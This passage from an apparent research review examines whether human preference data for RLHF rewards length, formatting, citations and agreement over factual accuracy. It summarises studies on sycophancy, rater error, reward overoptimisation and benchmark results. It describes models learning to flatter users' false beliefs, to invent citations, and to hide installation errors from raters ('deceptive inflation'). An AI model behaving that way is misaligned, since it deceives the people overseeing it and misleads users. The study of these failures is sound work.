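This can happen without deliberately biased data. Zhang and colleagues also tested a model from an earlier project, which had gone through iterative DPO with a reward model trained on ordinary preference data. The model used bold type in 41.5% of its answers.

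The maths scores show that formatting can change a lot without a large loss of accuracy. But they are weak evidence about factual accuracy, which the experiment did not measure. High scores from a model judge can't replace that measurement, since *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that such judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

### Citations

A citation can help a reader check a claim, but it can also make a claim look well supported when it isn't. Miroyan and colleagues found in their search data that answers with more citations won more often, with a coefficient of 0.209. For about 800 conversations, they also had a language model split the answers into claims, read the cited web pages, and decide whether each page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it.

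Irrelevant citations had almost the same positive coefficient as supporting ones (0.27 against 0.29), while contradicting citations had no significant effect. Some of the citations marked as irrelevant pointed to pages on loosely related subjects. Others were attached to connections the model had invented, or to claims that differed subtly from what the page said. Users would have had to open the page and read it closely to notice many of these problems.

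Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational. Answers with more citations of any kind probably also make more claims, and users may be rewarding the extra information. A claim with an irrelevant citation may still be true. But if users had checked the sources and cared about what they found, supporting citations should have had a clear advantage over irrelevant ones.

The kind of source also affected the votes. Answers citing technical sites, community blogs and social media did somewhat better, while answers citing Wikipedia did somewhat worse. Raters may have had good reason to prefer other sources to Wikipedia. When Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers, they found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date, as with one question about sports news.

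Miroyan and colleagues entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary Arena with and without web search, and hid the search version's citations. Users showed no clear preference overall (143 votes for the search version, 156 for the other and 245 ties), but they significantly preferred the search version on factual lookups. Something in the text other than citations must explain that preference. It may have been greater accuracy, but the search version also tended to give more precise dates, names and figures, which can impress a reader who doesn't check them.

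### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false, bears most directly on factual accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin in 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic, or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen when the others were equal.

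Any one feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made raters more likely to prefer an answer. GPT-4 judged which answers were truthful, and its mistakes would tend to make the estimated effect of truthfulness too small.

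Agreement is often the right response because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study, therefore separated answers to valid claims from answers to invalid or disputed ones. A language model graded each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

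| Type of claim by the user | Anthropic crowdworkers | Arena users | Community Alignment annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Anthropic's crowdworkers, whose choices Sharma and colleagues also studied, favoured agreement much more when the user was right about a fact than when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. Arena users did the opposite. Community Alignment's annotators, who came from five countries, showed hardly any preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the differences may come from how each project collected its data, since Arena users vote on answers to their own questions, while Anthropic's crowdworkers were only playing the part of users.

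These gaps are not adjusted for length or other features. The regression by Sharma and colleagues controlled for such features but did not separate valid claims from invalid ones. It is therefore unclear how much of the reward for agreement is a reward for being right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even a justified preference for agreement could cause trouble in training. A reward model trained mostly on examples where users make valid claims might learn to reward agreement in general.

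Sharma and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare a correction of a misconception with an answer that endorsed it. The 266 misconceptions ranged from easy to hard, and the crowdworkers had no internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. Since they weren't the users who held these beliefs, the experiment tests how well people resist a persuasive falsehood but is weak evidence about whether they like to be agreed with. The false answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts.

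The reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human judgements, was much more likely to score a true correction above a false answer when the correction explained why the user was wrong. Without an explanation, the correction scored lower than the false answer 95% of the time. With one, the correction usually scored higher, although for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

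### Do these preferences mean that raters ignore the truth?

We can't answer this question from Arena's regression, because it doesn't measure accuracy. The coefficient for length could be positive whether raters care a great deal about truth or not at all. We can't answer it from the pairs that Zhang and colleagues used either, because both answers in a pair make the same claims, so a rater who chooses the one with bold type doesn't sacrifice accuracy.

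Zhang and colleagues also give two examples in which formatting outweighed a difference in content. In each, GPT-4 preferred answer B to answer A until A had bold type or a list. One task was to calculate the length of a shadow, and both answers correctly gave about 148.5 metres. The other was to say what the last word at the end of the world would be. Formatting may have outweighed rigour or depth here, but neither example shows GPT-4 choosing a less accurate answer because of its formatting.

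For RLHF, it matters how much good presentation it takes to make up for an error. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, come closest to measuring this, because they varied errors and length separately. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited them by hand. Some versions had factual errors, others had spelling or grammatical errors, and each kind came in lengths of about 100 and 50 words. The major errors were obvious; for example, one answer about stress recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

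The judges were 377 crowdworkers and 20 "experts", whom Wu and Aji define as people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. Wu and Aji converted the judges' choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
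| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major factual errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 |
| Grammatical errors only, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

The crowdworkers rated the long answers with major errors 55 points above the short correct ones, which implies that they would choose the long answer about 58% of the time. The experts would choose the short correct answer about 69% of the time. When both answers were correct, both groups preferred the long version, the experts by 133 points and the crowdworkers by 121. The groups differed far more in how they treated errors. Among 100-word answers, several major errors lowered the rating by 66 points with the crowdworkers and by 270 with the experts.

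So the experts preferred longer answers but still penalised falsehoods. Their ratings are imprecise because they rest on only 200 comparisons, and in Wu and Aji's count of all choices, the experts favoured longer answers less than the crowdworkers did. But the large difference in the penalty for errors is unlikely to be noise.

The crowdworkers seem to have penalized errors so little mainly because they did not notice them. In a second round, Wu and Aji asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language. Even on accuracy alone, the crowdworkers gave short answers with major errors 955 points and short correct answers 963. The experts gave them 787 and 1040. Some crowdworkers may hardly have read the answers, although the form made them wait 20 seconds before submitting.

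The accuracy ratings also suggest that length itself makes an answer seem more accurate. Neither the long correct answers nor the short correct ones had any planted errors, but the experts rated the long ones 140 points higher for accuracy, and the crowdworkers rated them 93 points higher.

### When presentation helps

Presentation is useful when it helps readers find, understand or check what an answer says, and misleading when it makes them more confident in a claim without giving them a better reason to believe it. A citation is useful if the page supports the claim and misleading otherwise. Numbering makes the steps of a recipe easier to follow, but it can also make a list of invented reasons look more carefully considered.

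In *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to the RLHF textbook, Lambert defends the first kind. He argues that style is closely tied to information and that people have good reason to value it, as when a book that retells known material becomes a bestseller. One example is Starling Beta, a 2024 model that rose ten places on Arena after preference training. Its answers became longer, but in a way that Lambert thinks helped the people rating them. The Llama 3 chat models, by contrast, did well on Arena with answers that were more succinct and clever than their rivals'.

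This is a good reply to anyone who treats every preference for style as a mistake. It's less reassuring about facts, because Lambert's examples show only that people liked the answers, which they might do whether the presentation was useful or misleading. Lambert also grants that longer answers can seem more trustworthy to people who judge them quickly, and that many developers have made their models too chatty. Qwen's developers reported in 2023 that DPO improved human preference ratings but lowered benchmark scores.

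Testing whether formatting helps or misleads raters would take an experiment with people that randomly varies both accuracy and formatting. If formatting helps, raters should find more errors in a well-formatted answer, or understand it better. If it misleads, they should trust false claims more without getting better at spotting them. A 100-word answer usually contains more information than a 50-word one, as it probably did in Wu and Aji's study, so a fair test of length would compare an answer with a padded version that makes the same claims.

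In August 2024, LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting with Arena's users. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang), the version of the announcement on Arena's current website, still lists these trials as future work.

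## Do raters' errors cancel out with more data?

More data cancels out random errors, but not errors that consistently favour one kind of answer. If raters make mistakes at random, they still choose the better answer more often on average, and a developer can make up for the noise by collecting more labels. But if raters who haven't checked the facts tend to choose the more polished answer, extra labels only measure that tendency more precisely, and training then strengthens it.

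### What averaging repairs

Suppose careful raters would choose answer A over answer B with probability $P$, but each label flips with probability $e$, whatever the answers say. A label in favour of A can arise in two ways: the rater prefers A and the label stays as it is, or the rater prefers B and the label flips. The share of labels for A is therefore

$$(1-e)P + e(1-P) = e + (1-2e)P$$

If $P = 0.7$ and $e = 0.2$, A gets 62% of the labels instead of 70%, which is still a majority. For any pair, errors don't change which response gets more labels as long as $e$ is below one half. At one half the labels are random, and above that the order reverses.

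The noise shrinks A's lead over an even split from 20 percentage points to 12, so establishing that lead with the same confidence takes about 2.8 times as many labels. It also reduces the fitted reward difference from 0.85 to 0.49, so the same training setting moves the policy less. A developer can fix the first problem by collecting more labels and the second by weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

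Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested how well reward models cope with noise of this kind. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, so they knew the true preference behind every label. They then trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. In one version, the large model always chose the answer it scored higher. In another, it chose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. The small models then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each new prompt, and the researchers measured how much this improved the score the large model gave.

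The improvement kept growing with more comparisons, even with a third of the labels reversed, but it grew slowly. Aouad and colleagues prove that in a simplified model, where the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution, the gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is how far the policy may move from its starting point (measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence), $\sigma$ is the spread of the rewards, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The experimental results fitted the predicted dependence on $\sqrt{\log M}$ well, though slightly less well with noisy labels. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%, and doubling the data from there adds less than 3%.

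The noise in this experiment was close to the least harmful kind. Bradley-Terry errors are independent and fall mostly on close calls, where choosing the wrong answer does little harm. Human raters may also miss large errors, and different raters may miss them for the same reason.

### Why a majority vote helps less than it should

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues gives a rough idea of how independent raters' mistakes are. If every rater had a 75% chance of being right about every sentence (the average for a single rater in that study), independently of the others, a majority of five would be right with probability

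$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.75^{k}\,0.25^{5-k} \approx 0.90$$

The study collected an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, but the majority was right only 80.6% of the time. Majority voting therefore improved accuracy by little more than a third as much as the formula predicts.

One possible reason is that some sentences are harder than others. Another is that some sentences mislead most people. The table shows what would happen in three invented cases where a single rater is right 75% of the time on average.

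| Chance that a rater judges a sentence correctly | One rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% for every sentence | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| 95% for half of the sentences, 55% for the other half | 75% | 80% | 92% |
| 90% for three quarters of the sentences, 30% for the rest | 75% | 78% | 75% |

With five raters, hard sentences and misleading ones lead to almost the same accuracy, close to what Jain and colleagues observed. With 101 raters, the results differ widely. If raters do slightly better than chance on the hard sentences, a larger vote eventually gets most of them right. If a quarter of the sentences mislead most people, a larger vote is nearly certain to get those sentences wrong, and 101 raters do no better than one.

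The sentences in the study did vary in difficulty. The majority of human raters was right on 71.3% of the 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was least confident, which implies about 82% on the rest. But 5.5 ratings per sentence are too few to show how many sentences most raters would get wrong. Raters probably share some errors, since people who look up the same claim will often read the same search results. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring, because Jain and colleagues counted ties as "inaccurate" and the specialists who supplied the correct answers may sometimes have been wrong.

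Developers rarely collect even five votes on one pair of answers. They rely on the reward model to pool labels from different prompts, and this changes which errors cancel. One rater's mistake about a lake and another's about a tower are unrelated if both were slips. But if both raters chose the wrong answer because it was longer, the reward model can learn from both mistakes to score longer answers higher.

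### How optimisation amplifies a shared preference

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out how training affects a preference of this kind. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, so the result is not due to a shortage of data.

It is convenient to write $b$ for $1/\beta$, so that the ideal policy weights each answer by $e^{br}$ and a larger $b$ means more optimisation pressure. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter β for this quantity.) Now take some trait, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, and let $g$ be 1 for answers that have it and 0 for answers that don't. Training changes the share of answers with the trait by

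$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{start}}\!\left(g,\ e^{br}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\!\left[e^{br}\right]}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the trait becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the weight $e^{br}$ among the starting model's answers, whether or not anyone rewards the trait deliberately.

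For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average weight between answers with and without the trait, where $p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that have it. If the starting model almost never agrees with a false belief, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, and moderate pressure increases that agreement only slightly. A model that starts out reliably accurate is therefore partly protected from its raters' errors.

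When pressure is weak, $e^{br}$ is approximately $1 + br$, so only average rewards matter. The trait grows if answers with it score higher on average than answers without it. This gap in rewards comes from what Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs, in which only one answer has the trait. The log-odds that raters choose the answer with the trait, averaged over mixed pairs, equal the gap if the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly. If the model is only approximately right, a large enough average still guarantees a gap in the same direction.

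Suppose raters choose a polished false answer over a plain true one 60% of the time. The false answer's reward is then higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.405. If the starting model gives the false answer 30% of the time and the true one otherwise, the ideal policy behaves as follows.

| Optimisation pressure $b$ | Factor applied to the odds of the false answer | Share of false answers |
|---|---|---|
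| 0 (before training) | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 49% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 76% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 96% |

More labels make this outcome more certain. With 100 labels, the margin of error on the raters' 60% preference is about 10 points, so a developer could by luck find hardly any preference. With 10,000 labels, the margin is one point, and the reward model will almost certainly learn to score false answers higher. Random flips would reduce the harm. If one label in five flipped at random, the measured preference would fall to 56%, and the share of false answers at $b = 5$ would fall from 76% to 59%. But the same flips would weaken every correct preference in the data.

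Flattering answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward, as Shapira and colleagues prove with a constructed case. Suppose nine in ten flattering answers beat a plain correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so crude that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose flattery over correction 54% of the time, but the crude answer's heavy losses make flattery's average log-odds of winning slightly negative. Very weak optimisation would therefore reduce flattery, but stronger optimisation would increase it, because the crude answers would almost disappear and the other flattering answers would still usually beat the correction.

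Increasing the pressure $b$ can also reverse a bad trend. Suppose every flattering answer scores 1, one correction in twenty scores 3, and the other corrections score 0. If 30% of answers are flattering at first, that share rises to 37% at $b = 1$ but falls to 13% at $b = 2$, because the weight on the few high-scoring corrections grows fastest. A developer who has measured only the average rewards can therefore predict the effect of weak pressure, but not always that of strong pressure.

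### Testing the prediction on false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on questions from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and a maths dataset. In most of the prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer or asks whether the model is sure of its first answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

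On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user's error had a higher average reward than answers that corrected it. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The researchers then applied best-of-n selection to another model's answers. As $n$ grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less sycophantic on the others.

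The result went in the predicted direction, but the prediction was fairly safe because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and chose the answers. The result mainly shows that this model's biases carry over from one model's answers to another's. It does not link those biases to particular human labels. The instructions may also have changed the style of the answers, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or warmth, either of which could have raised the reward for agreement. A few prompts contain no false belief, including one in which the user guesses that the model's favourite colour is blue.

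They also compared a publicly released model before and after reinforcement learning, and found more sycophancy afterwards across the full set of prompts. Together with the selection experiment, this makes it hard to say that optimisation generally helps or harms truthfulness. Its effect depends on which answers the reward model scores highest for a given question.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt labels the answers, because people favour answers that match their misconceptions. They did not test this. The comparison by Bhattacharjee and colleagues offers mixed support, since Arena users favoured agreement more than Anthropic's crowdworkers did on invalid moral claims but not on factual ones.

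### When the deciding fact is out of sight

A careful and consistent rater can still reward the wrong answer if they can't see the fact that decides which answer is right. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a rater who sees only part of what a system did, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer whatever has the higher expected value under that belief. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, they prove that RLHF then trains the policy to maximise how good its behaviour looks to this rater, even with unlimited comparisons. The result extends to DPO.

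Lang and colleagues' main example is an assistant that installs software while the rater reads the log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it, or tried, failed and hid the error. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer this log to one with an error message, so the assistant learns to hide its errors. They call this deceptive inflation, because the assistant improves its rating by making the rater overestimate its performance.

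A suspicious rater causes the opposite problem, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message, so the rater assumes the assistant skipped it. The assistant learns to print a long log as proof, although the rater would rather not read one. Lang and colleagues prove that training produces deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when the policy that looks best to raters is not among the truly best ones and the truly best policy doesn't look best to them.

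A rater who doesn't open a citation is in the same position. Suppose the rater values a real citation at 1, an invented one at −1 and no citation at 0, and believes that nine in ten citations are real. Every unopened citation then looks worth 0.8 to the rater. If inventing citations is easier for the model than finding real ones, training will reward it for inventing them. The rater's belief may have been accurate when labelling began and become false as training changed the model. Lang and colleagues note that the problem disappears if the rater knows exactly how the model behaves and reasons perfectly, but they consider this unrealistic.

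A developer who knew the rater's beliefs could try to correct for them. This sometimes works, but if two outcomes always look the same to the rater, the labels contain information only about their average value. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant used the error-hiding command, so a developer can't learn from any number of labels how much the rater would object to the command. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a method that allowed for the rater's limited view found it in three. Lang and colleagues simulated the rater, so they knew its beliefs exactly, whereas a developer would have to estimate them. They also prove that small errors in this estimate do little harm if the labels leave no ambiguity like the one in the installation example.

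### Errors that the reward model adds

Even if every label were right, the reward model would still make mistakes, though more data reduces them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied these mistakes by removing rater error. They treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth, had it label 100,000 comparisons without noise, and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. When they optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models, the scores from those reward models kept rising, while the score from the 6-billion-parameter model rose and then fell.

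For best-of-n selection, the true score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(a - c\,d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $c$ are fitted constants. The gain is largest at $d = a/2c$, and at twice that distance it has vanished. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

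Simple random error can't explain the fall. Suppose the learned score is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Choosing answers with high scores then partly means choosing answers with lucky noise, and the true reward rises by only a fraction of the rise in the score:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

With equal variances, the fraction is one half. The developer gets less improvement than the score indicates, but more optimisation still helps. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to patterns that stop holding as the answers change. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

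With more comparisons, the true score peaked higher and fell less afterwards. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons improved the true score substantially, but going through the same data four times instead of once did not improve it. DPO, which does not use a separate reward model, has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 paper, found that the reinforcement learning formula also described the results of DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the truth.

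Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people really want, as when labellers choose an answer that only appears to meet their intent. Training the reward model on more comparisons doesn't close that gap, and may even increase its effects. The bound that Aouad and colleagues derived implies that a developer with more comparisons can safely optimise harder. That is sound advice for a real preference, but with a 60% preference for polished falsehoods, optimising harder means moving down the table above, from 49% false answers to 76% or more.

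### Are inconsistent labels random?

There is little evidence on whether human error is mostly random, and most of it doesn't concern facts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets in which the same people had rated similar material more than once, on scales of about 100 points. PRISM contains ratings of chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. The researchers counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

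Inconsistent ratings tend not to cancel out if they err mostly in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards leniency.

Part of this pattern could arise without any such leaning. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and someone who picks numbers at random averages about 50. If most of the prompts deserve high ratings, both effects would make consistent annotators look stricter. But the random answers would still distort an average by pulling it towards the middle of the scale, just as random flips pull a preference towards one half. The averages might still be good enough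 for comparing two prompts, but they might not be good enough for deciding whether one prompt exceeds a fixed threshold of harm.

These were judgements of harm and quality, and people may well be more consistent about facts they can look up. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable when one answer is clearly better, but suspect that raters have little preference between routine factual answers. They did not test whether removing inconsistent annotators improves a reward model.

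Consistency is also a poor test for the errors that matter most here. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and so passes every consistency check without measuring helpfulness. A rater who believes the myth about the brain would pass too. Repeated labels can reveal carelessness, but finding a shared misconception requires comparing the labels with known facts.

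Shared instructions and working conditions could also move many raters in the same direction. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming people to hold different beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which of its behaviours they preferred. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that prolonged stress might similarly make raters favour answers that offer immediate comfort. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but measured no raters. Most of the evidence that such work is distressing comes from content moderation, and much less is known about people who compare chatbots' answers.

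Their arithmetic applies to any shared influence, though. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. The overall preference for comforting answers then rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, whether a thousand people or a million do the labelling. That gives comforting answers a reward lead of 0.12. At $b = 5$, this would raise the share of comforting answers from 30% to 44%.

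Correlation between raters makes such a shift harder to detect. If raters work in groups of $n$, and the labels of any two people in a group have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ raters are only as informative as

$$\frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, who would count as about 48. The margin of error on an even split would grow from about 3 points to 14, easily enough to hide a 3-point shift. The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, since nobody has directly measured it among RLHF raters.

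If the hypothesis is right, raters' preferences should drift during long sessions, and raters on the same project should drift together when the share of distressing prompts rises. Testing this requires records of who labelled what, when they labelled it, and what they had seen beforehand. Public preference datasets seldom include all of this, so the developers who hold the records can best run the test.

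## Have models become more accurate after training on human preferences?

Preference training has usually made models less likely to repeat popular misconceptions. It has hardly changed how much they know, and some chat models make more false claims than their pretrained versions when they write at length. These results come from different tests, so they don't contradict one another. Several of the losses in accuracy had already appeared before preference training, while the models were learning to imitate written answers.

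### What the tests measure

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. One question is whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, and the right answer is yes. In some versions of the test the model writes a short answer, and in others it chooses from several options. A good score means that the model tends to avoid these falsehoods, but it is weak evidence that the model knows much about obscure subjects. An evasive answer such as "I have no comment" counts as true, so researchers often report the share of answers that are both true and informative.

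SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has short questions, each with a single correct answer, such as a name or a date. Graders mark each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The score depends mainly on how many facts the model can recall and on whether it guesses or declines to answer when it can't recall one.

For long answers, the usual measure is factual precision, the share of checkable claims that evidence supports. A common tool called FActScore splits a text such as a biography into small claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. Precision doesn't measure how much an answer says, so an answer with three claims, all true, scores 100%, while one with 25 claims, 20 of them true, scores 80%.

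The three measures can therefore change independently. A model that learns to reject myths will do better on TruthfulQA, but its SimpleQA score need not change if it recalls no more facts than before. If it also learns to write longer answers, its precision may fall, because the extra details are often the ones it is least likely to get right.

The result can depend on how answers are scored, even when the questions are the same. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a study of where in training false claims arise, scored TruthfulQA answers with two measures of word overlap with reference answers. After preference training, one score fell from 0.37 to 0.03 and the other rose from 0.20 to 0.54. The researchers suspect this happened because the answers had become longer.

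### InstructGPT, stage by stage

Ouyang and colleagues published TruthfulQA results for each stage of InstructGPT's training, so readers can see which stages produced the gains. The figures here are for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. Other models, trained to grade answers, did the scoring.

| Stage | True answers | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, before any of this training | 28.4% | 25.1% |
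| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| After RLHF | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| After RLHF mixed with further pretraining (the released version) | 71.2% | 68.9% |

Supervised training nearly doubled the share of true answers, but mostly by making the model evasive, since the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only two points. After RLHF, almost every true answer was also informative. RLHF therefore seems to account for nearly all of the increase in answers that were both true and informative. This estimate is approximate because RLHF started from a supervised model with less training than the one in the table.

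The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-3, because TruthfulQA includes some questions chosen for their ability to fool it. Leaving those questions out reduced InstructGPT's advantage by only a couple of points. But at the smallest size, the released version of InstructGPT gave slightly fewer true answers than GPT-3.

Human raters can also catch common misconceptions more easily than many other errors. A rater who has heard that it is a myth that people use only 10% of their brains can reject the claim without looking it up. Raters are less likely to recognise an error in an unfamiliar person's biography, or to question a strange premise that the model treats as reasonable. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered that some experts think a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspect that the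 training prompts contained too few false premises.

InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, invented content less often than GPT-3 but more often than a supervised model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues looked at tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only information from the prompt. GPT-3 made something up in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the model, puts InstructGPT's rate at 17.2% and the supervised model's at 7.8%. Learning from demonstrations had thus removed most of the inventions, and InstructGPT's rate was more than twice that of the supervised model.

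These rates combine three model sizes and depend on labellers noticing made-up information, which they often miss. The supervised model may also have written shorter answers, which leave less room for invention. Even so, it would be wrong to cite the fall from 41% to 21% as an effect of training on human preferences.

RLHF also made the model worse at answering questions about a passage. On SQuADv2, a reading test scored out of 100 by word overlap with the right answer, the largest model's score fell from 64.3 to 57.7 after supervised training and to 43.7 after RLHF. Mixing in more pretraining raised the score to 59.9, but that version did about six points worse on TruthfulQA. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model did not fix the problem, even when a test on the smallest model used 100 times the usual strength.

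### GPT-4 and Llama 2-Chat

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports a similar result for a much stronger model. Before post-training, GPT-4 was only slightly better at TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, but after RLHF it was far better. But on multiple-choice exams, GPT-4 did equally well on average with and without RLHF, and OpenAI attributes its exam ability mainly to pretraining. Post-training also made the model's confidence less reliable as a sign that its answers were right.

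The TruthfulQA gain has two weaknesses as evidence that training on human preferences makes models more accurate. "After RLHF" means after all of post-training, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the preference comparisons rather than the other data. OpenAI also did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions. If the data did contain them, some of the gain would be memorisation.

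In the GPT-4 Technical Report, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal factuality tests, which were designed to be difficult. This is good evidence that GPT-4 was more accurate, but weak evidence that RLHF caused the improvement, because both models had been through post-training and GPT-4 also had a stronger base model.

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) also reported in *Llama 2* that Meta's Llama 2-Chat did better on TruthfulQA than the pretrained model. Like OpenAI's comparison, this one measures the combined effect of supervised training and RLHF. When Lin and colleagues later tested Llama 2-Chat on biographies, however, it did much worse than the pretrained model.

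### Better answers from the same knowledge

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, 2024) isolated the effect of preference training more cleanly. They started with Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised training, and used DPO to train a separate copy on each of 14 preference datasets. They measured knowledge with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The table shows some of the datasets.

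| Preference data | Who chose the better answer | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | – | 56.6 | 55.4 |
| AlpacaFarm | People | 56.1 | 55.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | People | 56.7 | 55.7 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | People | 58.5 | 55.4 |
| HelpSteer | People | 60.3 | 55.2 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | People | 65.6 | 54.7 |
| AlpacaFarm | GPT-4 | 57.7 | 55.3 |
| Nectar | Models | 68.2 | 55.3 |
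| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 69.3 | 55.3 |

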